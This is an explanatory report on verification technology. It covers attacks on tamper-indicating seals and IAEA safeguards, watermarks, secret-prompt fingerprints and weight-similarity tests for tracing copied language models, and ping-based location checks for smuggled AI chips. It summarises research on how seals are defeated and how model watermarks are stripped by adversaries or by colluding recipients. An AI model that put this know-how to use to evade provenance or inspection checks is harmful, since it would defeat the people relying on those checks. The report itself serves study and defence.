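| Median time | – | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Longest time | 125 minutes | 2 hours | about 30 minutes |
| Mean cost of tools and supplies | $56 | $126 | $78 |
| Median cost of tools and supplies | – | $8 | $5 |
| Highest cost | $750 | $3,000 | – |
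| Median time to devise the attack | – | 36 minutes | 12 minutes |

The last column leaves out the slower attacks on each design, so its shorter times do not mean that seals got worse. A few difficult attacks pull the means well above the medians. Half of the 289 attacks on 198 seals took 1.4 minutes or less, but the slowest took two hours.

The times exclude practice, which often took much longer than devising the attack. In the forger's arithmetic from the first section, the equipment cost F was typically only about $5 for the fastest attacks, and the cost c of repeating the attack on another seal of the same design was about 9 cents. An intruder who already has the skill therefore risks little except the penalty if caught.

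### Expensive seals and electronic seals

Price made almost no difference to how long a seal took to defeat, although the team had expected expensive seals to be harder. Across the first 94 designs, the correlation between price and defeat time was 0.08, so price accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in time. An extra dollar per seal added less than one second. In the study of 244 seals, it added 0.3 seconds.

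These averages are a little misleading because the most expensive seals cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. A few very expensive designs therefore largely determine the slope of a fitted straight line, which could hide a real difference among ordinary seals. But Johnston and Garcia also looked separately at seals costing less than a dollar and found no advantage in the more expensive ones.

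The evidence on electronic seals is thinner, since they made up only three of the first 94 designs and six of the 198. The team defeated all six, but that is too few to show how electronic seals compare with mechanical ones in general, and electronics have changed a lot since. Johnston's explanation for their weakness may still hold, though. An electronic seal has more parts to attack, and inspectors tend to trust the reading device, so they may accept a good reading even when the seal is visibly damaged.

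Radio tags and bar codes create a similar risk because they identify a container but do not show whether anyone has opened it. *Nuclear Safeguards and Security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005) describes organisations that adopt such tags for stocktaking and gradually come to rely on them for security.

### How much better inspection would have caught

A defeat fools a particular inspection, and a more careful one might expose it. Johnston and Garcia, in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, sort defeats by the level of inspection they survive, from a routine check to forensic analysis in a laboratory. For about 15 per cent of the 289 defeats, they knew of no method that would reveal the tampering. Known methods would have revealed the rest, but some of those methods might be impractical for any customs post to use on every container.

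The team judged that 58 per cent of the 289 attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures and that another 30 per cent had workable but costlier ones. The remedy was more often to change how people installed and checked the seal than to change the seal itself. For many designs, knowing the most likely attacks and looking for signs of them would have helped staff a great deal.

Users seldom made these changes. Johnston and Garcia describe security managers who were alarmed by a demonstration, relaxed when they heard there was an easy fix, and then never adopted it. Manufacturers also have a reason not to explain how to spot an attack, since doing so means admitting that the attack works.

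### How far to trust the results

The team's 100 per cent success rate partly reflects its method. Its members believed that every security device has weaknesses and that an assessment that finds none is worthless, so they had a strong reason to keep looking. They found most attacks quickly, which is better evidence that the seals were weak.

The team never tested most of its attacks realistically. By 2006 it had developed 393, and it had proved only 7 per cent of them, or about 28, in blind trials with the people who used or inspected the seals. Another 7 per cent passed a less formal examination. After a demonstration or briefing, users accepted that a further 52 per cent would work. The team judged the remaining 34 per cent by itself, because it had no users or application to test them against. Sponsors were rarely willing to pay for blind trials.

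Laboratory conditions favoured the attackers. The published times are for a well-practised person working undisturbed, whereas a thief in a lorry park first has to get past the fence and the guards, and may then get only one attempt in the dark. The trials also favoured the inspectors in some ways. Security managers often sent their best staff, who knew they were taking part in a test and looked harder than usual. The attackers also had simpler tools, less time and less money than a wealthy opponent would have.

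None of this shows how often people defeat seals in practice. Inspection records cannot give the rate, because a defeat succeeds only if inspectors miss it. Theft figures do not help much either, because estimates vary widely and a thief who does not mind being discovered can simply break the seal. Johnston cites estimates of American cargo losses from $2 billion to $150 billion a year.

The studies also come from a single team, which was developing its own replacement for conventional seals. Johnston and Garcia held patents on some new designs. The team's claims for the new designs deserve the same scrutiny it gave other people's designs, but its interest in them is no reason to reject the studies' results, especially since it also suggested cheap improvements to existing seals.

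### Anti-evidence seals

A conventional seal has to preserve evidence of an opening until an inspector arrives, which may be weeks later. During that time an intruder can hide the damage or fit a fresh seal. The Los Alamos team proposed an "anti-evidence" seal, which starts with secret information showing that nobody has opened the container and erases that information at the first sign of entry. To hide the opening, an intruder would have to recreate the erased information.

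*New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, by Johnston, Warner and colleagues, describes a prototype called the Time Trap, which sits inside the container. When the owner switches it on, the seal picks a random number as a key, which the owner records. Every minute, the seal combines the key with the time to compute a new two-letter code. When a light sensor or another sensor detects that the container is open, the seal erases the key and permanently displays the time of opening and the code for that minute.

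Suppose a thief opens a lorry at 2:00 in the morning and the customer opens it at 9:00. The customer expects to see 9:00 and the right code for that time. The thief can only guess that code, because it can't be worked out from the 2:00 code and the key that would have produced it is gone. The code has two letters, each from a set of 13, so there are 169 possible codes and a single guess has a 0.59 per cent chance of being right.

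Longer secrets are harder to guess. A cheaper prototype with five lights uses a two-digit number with only 25 possible values, so a guess has a 4 per cent chance of being right. In one version of another prototype, a device speaks the names of three foods, each from a list of 256, which allows 256³, or almost 17 million, possible sequences. Parts for the prototype seals cost between $5 and $20, although some also needed a separate reader.

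The design also deals with inspectors who skip their rounds. If headquarters knows the code and the inspector does not, the inspector can report it correctly only by looking at the seal.

An intruder could defeat the seal without guessing if the sensor missed the intrusion, the erasure failed, or the owner didn't keep the key secret. A flat battery looks the same as a break-in, so the owner will get some false alarms. Johnston and colleagues rated the Time Trap's security as high, but called their ratings "only speculation" because none of the prototypes was fully developed. Some chips also erase their secret keys when somebody tampers with the hardware.

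A seal can work without relying on a secret. *New Approaches to Tamper and Intrusion Detection for Safeguards and Transport Security* (Johnston, Garcia and colleagues, 2003) includes seals with a visible pattern that is very hard to reproduce, such as a scatter of reflective particles or the cut end of a bundle of optical fibres. The owner photographs the pattern when closing the seal and compares that photograph with a later one. Such patterns don't guarantee security, since the 94 designs the team had defeated by 1997 included two passive fibre-optic seals.

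### Seals in nuclear safeguards

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, call these safeguards the most important example of multinational nuclear treaty monitoring. At least 46 of the 244 seals the Los Alamos team studied were in use for nuclear safeguards.

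Under nuclear safeguards, plant operators record how much nuclear material they hold, and the state reports the figures to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors then visit to count items, weigh them and measure their radiation. Repeating every measurement on every visit would be slow, and some material is hard to reach once it is in storage. An inspector may therefore seal a container after measuring its contents, and cameras may record the storage area between visits. If the seal is intact and the camera record is complete, the IAEA can keep relying on the earlier measurement.

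When inspectors doubt a seal, they can measure the material again without first accusing anyone of tampering. A port cannot resolve such a doubt as easily if it does not know exactly what the container originally held.

Combining the checks also makes each one's weaknesses matter less. Suppose a seal would miss half of all secret openings, the cameras a fifth and a later measurement half. If these failures were independent, only 5 per cent of openings would escape all three. They are not fully independent, since the same plant staff may know where the cameras point, handle the seals and keep the accounts, so the real figure could be much higher. Even so, a thief or a cheating state would have to do more than open one seal.

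The IAEA's traditional seal is a coin-sized cup of copper and brass that closes over the ends of a wire loop. It dates from the 1960s, and Nuclear Engineering International describes it as one of the main tools for detecting unauthorised access to nuclear material. The inspector removes the used seal and sends it to IAEA headquarters in Vienna, where technicians compare marks inside the cap with an image recorded before the seal was issued. The technicians therefore have a reference that most cargo inspectors lack, but they get the result only after the inspector has left the site.

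Other IAEA seals give faster results. Inspectors can check a passive fibre-optic seal on site by comparing patterns. An electronic seal sends light through a fibre-optic loop and records each time the loop is opened or closed. The IAEA can read some of these records remotely. As an alternative to the metal cup, the agency has developed a newer passive seal that inspectors can verify in the field.

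The IAEA still has a harder task than a company guarding its own warehouse, because the possible cheat is a state that owns the building, has far more resources than a cargo thief and is alone with the seals between visits. Johnston and colleagues point out that inspectors are sometimes not allowed to handle containers and can only watch plant staff attach or remove the seals. Few seals were designed for that situation. Johnston and colleagues also consider it unfortunate that international safeguards often rely on much the same technology and expertise as domestic ones, because the two tasks are so different. In 2005 Johnston's team also criticised the agency for doing little or no background checking on its employees, including inspectors.

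Seals may help even when their technical security is poor. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) questions many treaty-monitoring measures but says that weak ones can still build trust and give inspectors a reason to enter nuclear facilities. What inspectors notice there and learn from talking to staff can be very valuable.

In December 2002 North Korea removed IAEA seals and cameras from its Yongbyon nuclear site and expelled the inspectors. The seals could not keep North Korea away from the spent fuel stored there, but other governments knew at once that the IAEA could no longer account for the fuel. The episode does not prove that the seals had prevented North Korea from removing fuel secretly, since it may have wanted an open confrontation.

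## Watermarks and fingerprints in model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights, or supplies them to a customer, cannot see where the file goes next. If a similar model later appears under another name or behind a paid service, the developer may want to show that it is a copy. The developer can plant a weight watermark before release and look for it later with a secret key, or rely on a model fingerprint, a trait that the model already has and that carries over to models derived from it. Many papers also use "fingerprint" for planted signals, but here those are called watermarks.

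Watermarks and fingerprints are both used to trace copies of a model, so anyone holding a copy without permission has a reason to remove them. Honest users can also damage a mark by accident when they fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of data), compress it by storing each weight with fewer digits, prune it by setting some weights to zero, or merge it with other models by combining their weights. A useful mark has to survive these changes and almost never appear in a model unrelated to the developer.

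### A secret pattern in the weights

The simplest watermark starts with a secret, random list of +1s and −1s, one for each weight. Before release, the developer adds a tiny amount e to every weight whose entry is +1 and subtracts e from every weight whose entry is −1. To test a suspect file, the developer multiplies each weight by its entry and adds up the results.

In an unmarked model the list has no connection with the weights, so the positive and negative products largely cancel. They do not cancel exactly. If there are d weights, with an average near zero and a standard deviation of s, the total varies by chance with a standard deviation of s√d. In a marked model, the original weights cancel in the same way but the planted changes do not. A change of +e times +1 is e, and a change of −e times −1 is also e, so together they add de to the total. Dividing this by the chance variation gives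 the detection score:

score = de / (s√d) = e√d / s

Suppose a model has 100 million weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the developer changes each by 0.00001, or one two-thousandth of the standard deviation. The score is the square root of the number of weights multiplied by that fraction, which is 10,000 divided by 2,000, or 5. An unmarked model would score 5 or more about 3 times in 10 million, so this is strong evidence against a single suspect. But a company that screened a million models against 1,000 keys would run a billion tests and get about 290 false alarms.

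The company can require a higher score, but it must then plant a slightly stronger mark. A marked model's score also varies by about 1 in either direction, so if the average is 5 and the company requires 5, it will miss half of the marked copies. The last column of the table shows the change per weight that puts the average two points above the required score, which catches about 98 per cent of marked copies.

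| Score required | False-alarm chance per test | False alarms in a billion tests | Change per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 in 100,000 | about 32,000 | 0.000012 |
| 5 | 3 in 10 million | about 290 | 0.000014 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | about 1 | 0.000016 |
| 7 | 1 in 800 billion | about 0.001 | 0.000018 |

Raising the requirement from 5 to 7 reduces false alarms more than 200,000-fold, and the change to each weight only has to be about 30 per cent larger. These odds apply only if the developer chose the list before seeing the suspect model. Someone who chose it afterwards could find a list to match any model, so a developer needs proof of when the list was chosen, such as a sealed copy left with a third party before release.

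The formula can also be used to estimate which changes weaken the mark most. Fine-tuning and compression alter the weights in ways unrelated to the secret list, so most of their effect cancels out. If they shift the weights by a tenth of s, a score of 5 falls only to 4.98. Setting a random 40 per cent of the weights to zero reduces it to 3.9. Merging the marked model with an unmarked one from the same base, by averaging their weights, reduces it to 2.5, because e is halved while s stays about the same.

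*LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) adapts this test to models that pass from one contributor to another. Each contributor adds a 32-bit mark with a private key. The key assigns a group of weights to each bit and a +1 or −1 to each weight. The sign of the group's total gives the value of the bit. If the total has the wrong sign or is too close to zero, the method adjusts weights in the group until the total clears a safety margin. It also repeats each bit in several parts of the model and takes a vote.

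Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models three times on medical, legal or mathematical data, adding a new contributor's mark after each round. At the end they could read every bit of all four marks. With two older methods, only about 50 per cent of the bits in some marks were correct, no better than guessing. In a separate test, the new method stored the marks of 12 contributors without error. Compression to 8 bits per weight did not damage the marks, and at 4 bits more than 90 per cent of each mark was still readable. After 60 per cent of the weights were randomly pruned, the worst-affected mark had 84 per cent of its bits correct.

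The tests used only small models from the OPT family, with up to 1.3 billion weights. Average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 47.5 to 47.3 per cent over the whole chain, but this is weak evidence that the marks are harmless. This result came from the smallest of the three models, and guessing would score about 42 per cent on those benchmarks, so the model had little ability to lose.

Zhang and colleagues accept a claim if at least 75 per cent of the bits match. In 200 trials with invalid keys, their method wrongly accepted one, compared with 176 for one of the older methods. One in 200 is close to what chance predicts, since random guesses would match at least 24 of 32 bits about once in 286 tries. That rate is low enough for settling a dispute among a few contributors but too high for mass screening. The paper notes that the chance of a false match is at most the number of candidates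 times the rate for each one. A billion tests at this rate would produce about 3.5 million false alarms. Requiring all 32 bits to match would reduce the expected number to about 0.2, but would miss many compressed copies. A longer mark avoids this trade-off. The method also recovered a 512-bit mark in full, and random guesses would almost never match three-quarters of those bits.

### Reading the pattern from text

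A company that runs a copied model behind a paid service never has to show anyone the model's weights. *GaussMark* (2025) introduced a way to detect a pattern in the weights from the model's text alone. The developer adds small random amounts to some of the weights and records them as the key. To test a passage, the developer uses an unmarked copy of the model to calculate how each of those weights would have to change to make the passage more likely. If a marked model wrote the passage, these changes tend to line up with the key. The paper calls for further study of the method's effect on text quality before anyone deploys it.

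Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) improved the original method in *MarkTune* by training the marked model further. The training rewards text with a high detection score while keeping the model close to good human writing. They tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using passages of 200 tokens (words or parts of words). At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the test detected 96.4 per cent of marked passages, compared with 78.8 per cent for the original method. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a second model predicts the text, rose from 4.92 to 5.04 (lower is better).

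Detection was much weaker on short texts and on altered models.

| Condition | Marked passages detected |
|---|---|
| Unaltered model, 200 tokens | 96.4% |
| Unaltered model, 50 tokens | 41.4% |
| 20 per cent of weights pruned | 83.8% |
| Compressed to 8 bits | 75.4% |
| Merged with another model | 58.4% |
| Output heavily paraphrased | 25.4% |

Merging damaged the mark more than pruning or compression did, as the simple formula suggests. Zhao and colleagues report that the mark also survived 1,500 steps of a light form of fine-tuning, but they did not test fine-tuning that updates every weight. A second model of the same design and size, trained to imitate the marked one, inherited most of the signal. The test detected 91.6 per cent of its passages, compared with 98.2 per cent for the marked model.

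These figures are for single passages, but a developer can request many from a suspect service. Suppose it collects ten and flags the model if at least three test positive. If the results are independent, this would detect a merged model about 98 per cent of the time and wrongly flag about one unrelated model in 9,000. The real error rates are probably higher, because passages from one model resemble each other and may produce the same wrong result.

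### Secret prompts

A developer can also train a model to give particular answers to prompts that nobody else knows. An early scheme, Instructional Fingerprinting, used eight prompts made of random characters, which the owner of a suspect service could easily notice and block. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) uses ordinary-looking questions with slightly unusual answers. For example, a marked model might reply "Deutsch" when asked for the official language of Germany. An unmarked model could say this too, so the developer counts the matches over many prompts. The paper reports planting 24,576 prompts in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In a version with 8,192 prompts, more than 60 per cent still produced the planted answers after fine-tuning.

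A large supply of prompts is useful because each may work only once. To convince a court or a hosting site, the developer has to reveal the prompt and the expected answer, and the accused company can then block it. Even a private test leaves the prompt in the company's logs. *Scalable Fingerprinting* therefore assumes that a revealed prompt is used up. If each accusation takes ten prompts, 24,576 would last for about 2,450 accusations, while eight would not be enough for one. Tax stamps avoid this problem because inspectors can check the same design on millions of bottles.

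Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues had much less success with these marks in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025). They tested both secret-prompt schemes on three models, using up to 1,024 prompts for the larger scheme. They put each model through six kinds of fine-tuning, and each scheme was reliable in only one of the 18 resulting tests. Both schemes failed on all three models when half of the weights were pruned. A brief standing instruction, such as one telling the model to reason before answering, defeated the larger scheme on two of the three. The smaller number of prompts and different training settings may explain part of the gap, and Gloaguen and colleagues were promoting a rival method. Still, the results suggest that planting more prompts does not help much if one change to the model can disable most of them together.

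### A signal spread over many answers

The rival method does not depend on any single prompt or answer. For each token that the model is about to write, a secret key and the preceding text divide the vocabulary into a green quarter and a red three-quarters. The developer trains the model to favour green tokens slightly, but only when someone writes to it in a chosen domain, such as French. An unmarked model picks green tokens about 25 per cent of the time. If a text has L tokens and G of them are green, the detection score is

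score = (G − 0.25L) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × L)

Suppose later changes have weakened the mark until the model picks green tokens only 26 per cent of the time. Answers of 200 tokens would average 52 green ones instead of 50. Chance moves that count by about 6, so the mark can't be detected from a single answer. A thousand answers would average 52,000 green tokens instead of 50,000. Chance moves this count by only about 194, so the excess of 2,000 gives a score above 10. In practice the test counts repeated phrases only once, which reduces the score somewhat.

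Gloaguen and colleagues asked each model 1,000 questions in French, which they estimate would cost about 20 US cents at commercial prices. They detected the mark in all 25 everyday conditions they tried, including fine-tuning, compression and pruning, and in five tests designed specifically to weaken it, one of which was further training on French conversations. Average scores on eight benchmarks changed by no more than a percentage point. On the French benchmark, the largest model's accuracy fell from 64 to 63 per cent.

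That benchmark missed most of the harm to the model's French. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, reproduced the marked Llama-3.1-8B and asked it to write stories in French. Its perplexity was 28.27, compared with 4.63 for the unmarked model. Another AI model rated its stories an average of 3.73 out of 10, compared with 7.76 for the unmarked model's. In their tests, benchmark accuracy fell only from 64 to 61 per cent. Picking a correct answer evidently requires much less of a model than writing several paragraphs. They also found that the figure Gloaguen and colleagues had reported as perplexity was a different quantity.

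With the mark at half its original strength, perplexity was still more than twice as high as in the unmarked model, and at a quarter the test could no longer detect the mark reliably. Hwang and colleagues instead favour green tokens only where they were already among the model's most likely choices. Each answer is then weaker evidence, but a thousand answers together compensate. In two of their best settings, perplexity was only 2 to 4 per cent higher than in the unmarked model. Two of the four researchers had worked on *Scalable Fingerprinting*, so each side has now published unflattering tests of the other's method. Hwang and colleagues require a score of 4, which suits a developer with one suspect but would produce tens of thousands of false alarms in a mass screening, as the table above shows.

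### When someone tries to remove the mark

Most durability tests involve ordinary changes by users who are not thinking about the mark. Passing them, like a seal surviving a rough journey, shows little about whether the mark would withstand a determined opponent. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues acted as a dishonest company hosting a copied model. They defeated all ten recent schemes they examined while keeping the models useful to customers. Three of the five researchers had helped write *Scalable Fingerprinting*, so they had no obvious reason to discredit this kind of mark.

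Watermarks can still be useful despite this result, because many people who break a licence may not know that a mark exists or have the skill to remove it. But the developer cannot know how many copies have lost their marks, and a negative test does not rule out copying. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that no known weight watermark survives if an opponent trains a new model from scratch on the marked model's text.

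### Marking each recipient's copy

A developer that gives each customer's copy its own mark can trace a leak to its source, provided that one customer's key does not also detect another customer's mark. Zhao and colleagues tested text from one marked model with ten wrong keys, and each key falsely flagged between 0.8 and 1.4 per cent of passages, close to the intended 1 per cent. At that rate, with 2,048 customers, one passage from a leaked copy would on average implicate about 20 innocent customers, so the developer would need a stricter test or more text.

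Recipients who compare their copies pose a harder problem, because they can find where the marks differ. *Scalable Fingerprinting* considers a case with 2,048 copies in which three recipients work together. A rough calculation shows why the developer can still catch them. Suppose the developer has 8,192 secret prompts and plants each one in a random half of the copies. If the three recipients suppress every prompt that their copies do not all share, about 1,024, or an eighth, will remain. All of these were planted in each culprit's copy, but only about 512 of them would have been planted in an innocent recipient's copy.

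The method fails if enough recipients cooperate. Ten of them would have only about eight prompts in common. An innocent recipient's list has a 1 in 256 chance of including all eight, so about eight of the other 2,038 recipients would look as guilty as the ten. Cooperation also weakens patterns in the weights. If three recipients average their copies, each pattern keeps a third of its strength, and a score of 15 falls to 5.

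Individual marks work best for a short list of known customers. A developer could mark every public download differently, but anyone could collect as many copies as they wanted by using different names.

### Recognising a model without a planted mark

Developers have already released millions of models without watermarks, and nobody can add one to the copies in circulation. But a fine-tuned model keeps much of its parent's structure, while models that different teams train from scratch have almost unrelated weights, even if their designs are identical. Cisco has released a free tool that uses this difference to check whether one model derives from another. It compares five features of the weights, including the geometric relations between the numbers that represent words. It ignores the vocabulary, because unrelated developers often use the same one.

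Cisco tested the tool on 111 pairs of models, about half of them related, and it misclassified four. All four involved drastic rebuilding, in which developers had either trained a much smaller model to imitate a larger one or replaced the whole vocabulary for a specialist field.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *AWM* that their method perfectly separated 60 related pairs of models from 90 unrelated pairs. It compares the models' weight matrices in a way meant to cancel out deliberate rearrangement. It recognised descendants after six kinds of modification, including long further training, pruning and adding new kinds of input such as images. A comparison takes less than 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

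Correctly rejecting 90 unrelated pairs does not establish that false alarms are rare enough for mass screening. A test with a false-alarm rate of 3.3 per cent would still make no errors on 90 such pairs about one time in 20, yet it would produce 33,000 false alarms when comparing a million models with a single original. The real rate may be far lower, especially if the scores of related and unrelated pairs are far apart. With a keyed watermark, the developer can calculate the false-alarm rate from the random choice of key instead of estimating it from examples.

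### The Nemotron and Qwen study

In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), from Cisco and a company called VAIL, tested whether a model's ancestry can still be detected after another company has trained it further and released it under a new name. They used the Nemotron models from the American chipmaker Nvidia. According to public documentation, Nvidia built some of these on weights from Alibaba's Qwen models, some on Meta's Llama models and some on its own. Cisco's method compares a model's weights against a catalogue of 184 models, while VAIL's compares its responses to fixed inputs against a catalogue of 1,159.

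For each Nemotron model, the researchers used Cisco's method to find the 15 most similar models in the catalogue and VAIL's method to find the 100 most similar, then calculated what share of these were Qwen models.

| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share, Cisco (weights) | Qwen share, VAIL (behaviour) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
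| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order expected from the documentation. If the groups made no difference, an ordering this strong would arise about once or twice in 100,000 trials. But some of the models are close variants of one another, so the evidence is weaker than those odds suggest. Google's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, had exactly the expected share of Qwen neighbours under VAIL's method, so a large number of Qwen models in the catalogue does not explain the result.

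The two groups overlap considerably, which the averages do not show. Under VAIL's method, the Qwen share ranged from 0 to 54 per cent among models built on Qwen and from 1 to 38 per cent among those built on Nvidia's own weights, so a model with a share of 30 per cent could belong to either group. The study also confirmed an ancestry that was already public. It shows that traces of a base model can survive further training, but it does not show that this comparison could identify an undisclosed parent.

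Nvidia's own models resembled Qwen more than expected in their behaviour but not in their weights. Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain this, but Chang and colleagues could not rule out that differences between the two catalogues were the cause.

### What a match proves

If a suspect model strongly matches a key that the developer can date to before the release, the model probably descends from the marked file. The match does not show how the accused company obtained the file, which it may have bought in good faith from a supplier who had no right to sell it. An individual mark shows whose copy leaked, but thieves may have stolen it from that customer's computers. Investigators of cigarette smuggling can wait until hundreds of packs point to the same wholesaler, but a model may leak only once.

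Marks can also support false claims. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that someone could plant a mark in another company's model and then claim to own the model. They expect a real owner to need further evidence, such as records of the training data and computing, or even electricity bills. Zhang and colleagues' method can show which contributors' marks a model carries, but not who added theirs first. An original developer could answer a rival claim by producing an earlier file without the rival's mark.

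A match without a planted mark leaves more room for doubt. Chang and colleagues note that models may resemble each other because they share training data, design or a common teacher. They add that similarity does not show which model came first. Cisco's own rules require official documentation, verification of the model files or an authoritative outside analysis before two models can be declared related; statistical similarity is not enough. Chang and colleagues suggest using a match as grounds for further inquiry, much as a port might treat a doubtful seal.

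Even firm proof of copying may not lead to a penalty. Gloaguen and colleagues write that no precedent has established whether the restrictive licences on open-weight models are enforceable.

People have nevertheless acted on matches. In June 2024 the makers of Llama 3-V, a model that interprets images, withdrew it after Chinese developers showed that it closely matched their own MiniCPM model. Both models could read characters from ancient bamboo slips, a skill MiniCPM had learned from unpublished scans, and both made similar mistakes. This was part of the evidence, although nobody had planted the skill as a mark. Two of the makers, students at Stanford University, apologised publicly. The dispute ended without a ruling on the licence.

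In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model online. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model and said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy. He did not say whether the watermark had helped to identify the customer.

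## Verifying where AI chips are

Nobody can count the copies of a model file, but people can count the hardware needed to run them. The largest models run on AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications at once. A thief needs a supply of these chips to offer a stolen model to many users, and a rival needs far more of them to train a new one. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that only a handful of companies design and make the most advanced chips. The chips are also expensive. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal in which more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million, or about $37,000 each, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

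Governments that cannot track models can try to track chips instead, though a chip's location does not show which model it is running. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that chips will remain a chokepoint. Developers adapt their algorithms to weaker hardware, and smaller models are becoming more useful. Tracking chips works better for controlling large-scale training than for stopping someone from running a small model at home.

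### The scale of smuggling

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rules. By one estimate, smugglers still took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, writes that together these chips match the computing power of one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. At the price in the Russian deal, they would be worth about $17 billion.

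Tavenner's article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Feldgoise explains that estimates of chip smuggling start from more than ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered, which together give a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security then use statistical models to estimate the amount of undetected smuggling.

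The answer depends heavily on that hidden share. Suppose the known schemes moved 100,000 chips. If half of all smuggling is hidden, the total is 200,000, but if 90 per cent is hidden, it is a million. Trade records provide some independent evidence. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, combines Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It traces restricted chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer, to China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia, and examines who owns a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

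Smugglers have many opportunities to divert chips along the supply chain. Most AI chips sold abroad are American designs made outside the United States, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of IAPS says that in smuggling cases, a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips legally. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. A shipment can be a handful of chips or 10,000.

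BIS uses trade data, intelligence, tips from companies and occasional checks on foreign buyers to look for diverted chips. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices can reveal the diversion of a particular shipment but provide no information about the many shipments without them.

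Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was his first such acknowledgement. Huang said that Nvidia had complied with export law and had not knowingly diverted anything. His testimony leaves no serious dispute that smuggling happens, but it does not help in choosing between estimates of its size.

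### What the timing of a signal proves

Ping-based location verification uses the time a signal takes to travel between a chip and a trusted server at a known location. The server sends the chip a fresh challenge, and the chip returns an answer signed with its own secret key, so another device cannot answer for it. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the answer.

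Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, or two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the signal can have covered no more than 200t kilometres. Half of that was the outward journey, so the greatest possible distance d between the server and the chip, in kilometres, is

d = 200t / 2 = 100t

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. It may be much closer, because the signal is delayed by indirect cable routes, network congestion and the time the chip takes to compute its answer. The chip's holder can add more delay to make it seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer than it is, because the signal needs a minimum time to cover the distance.

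Suppose a company says that a chip is in Singapore when it is in Shenzhen, in southern China, about 2,600 kilometres away. If a server in Singapore pings the chip, the reply will take at least 26 milliseconds to arrive, even over a straight fibre.

| Round trip to the Singapore server | Greatest possible distance | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | The chip is not in Shenzhen |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | The chip is not in Shenzhen |
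| 25 ms | 2,500 km | The chip is not in Shenzhen, by a narrow margin |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | It could be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore on a slow connection |
| No answer | No limit | It could be smuggled, broken, switched off or still in its box |

A fast answer is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one is weak evidence that it is far away, because congestion can also delay answers. The server can reduce false alarms by sending many pings and keeping the fastest answer. If congestion slows nine answers out of ten and the delays are independent, the chance that all of 50 answers are slow is about half a per cent. A chip in Shenzhen would not answer in under 26 milliseconds, however many pings the server sent.

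A server in Hong Kong, right beside Shenzhen, would not reliably catch the smuggled chip. An answer within 2 milliseconds would place the chip less than 200 kilometres from Hong Kong, but the holder could delay the answer to make the chip appear to be almost anywhere. The check therefore works only if owners have to show that their chips are close to where they should be, and if the regulator treats a late or missing answer as a reason to investigate. The answer then serves as a permission mark instead of a tracing mark.

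The calculation also does not show that the chip is in Singapore, because a circle of 1,000 kilometres around the city includes much of Malaysia and Indonesia. IAPS distinguishes the general problem of finding a chip from the narrower one of showing that it is not in a forbidden country, which it considers much closer to a practical solution.

Ruling out China is harder near its border. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from China, so a server there would have to receive the chip's reply within about 1.4 milliseconds. Delays in the equipment could use up much of that time. Using several servers helps, because each reply time places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).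 That corresponds to a round trip of about a third of a millisecond.

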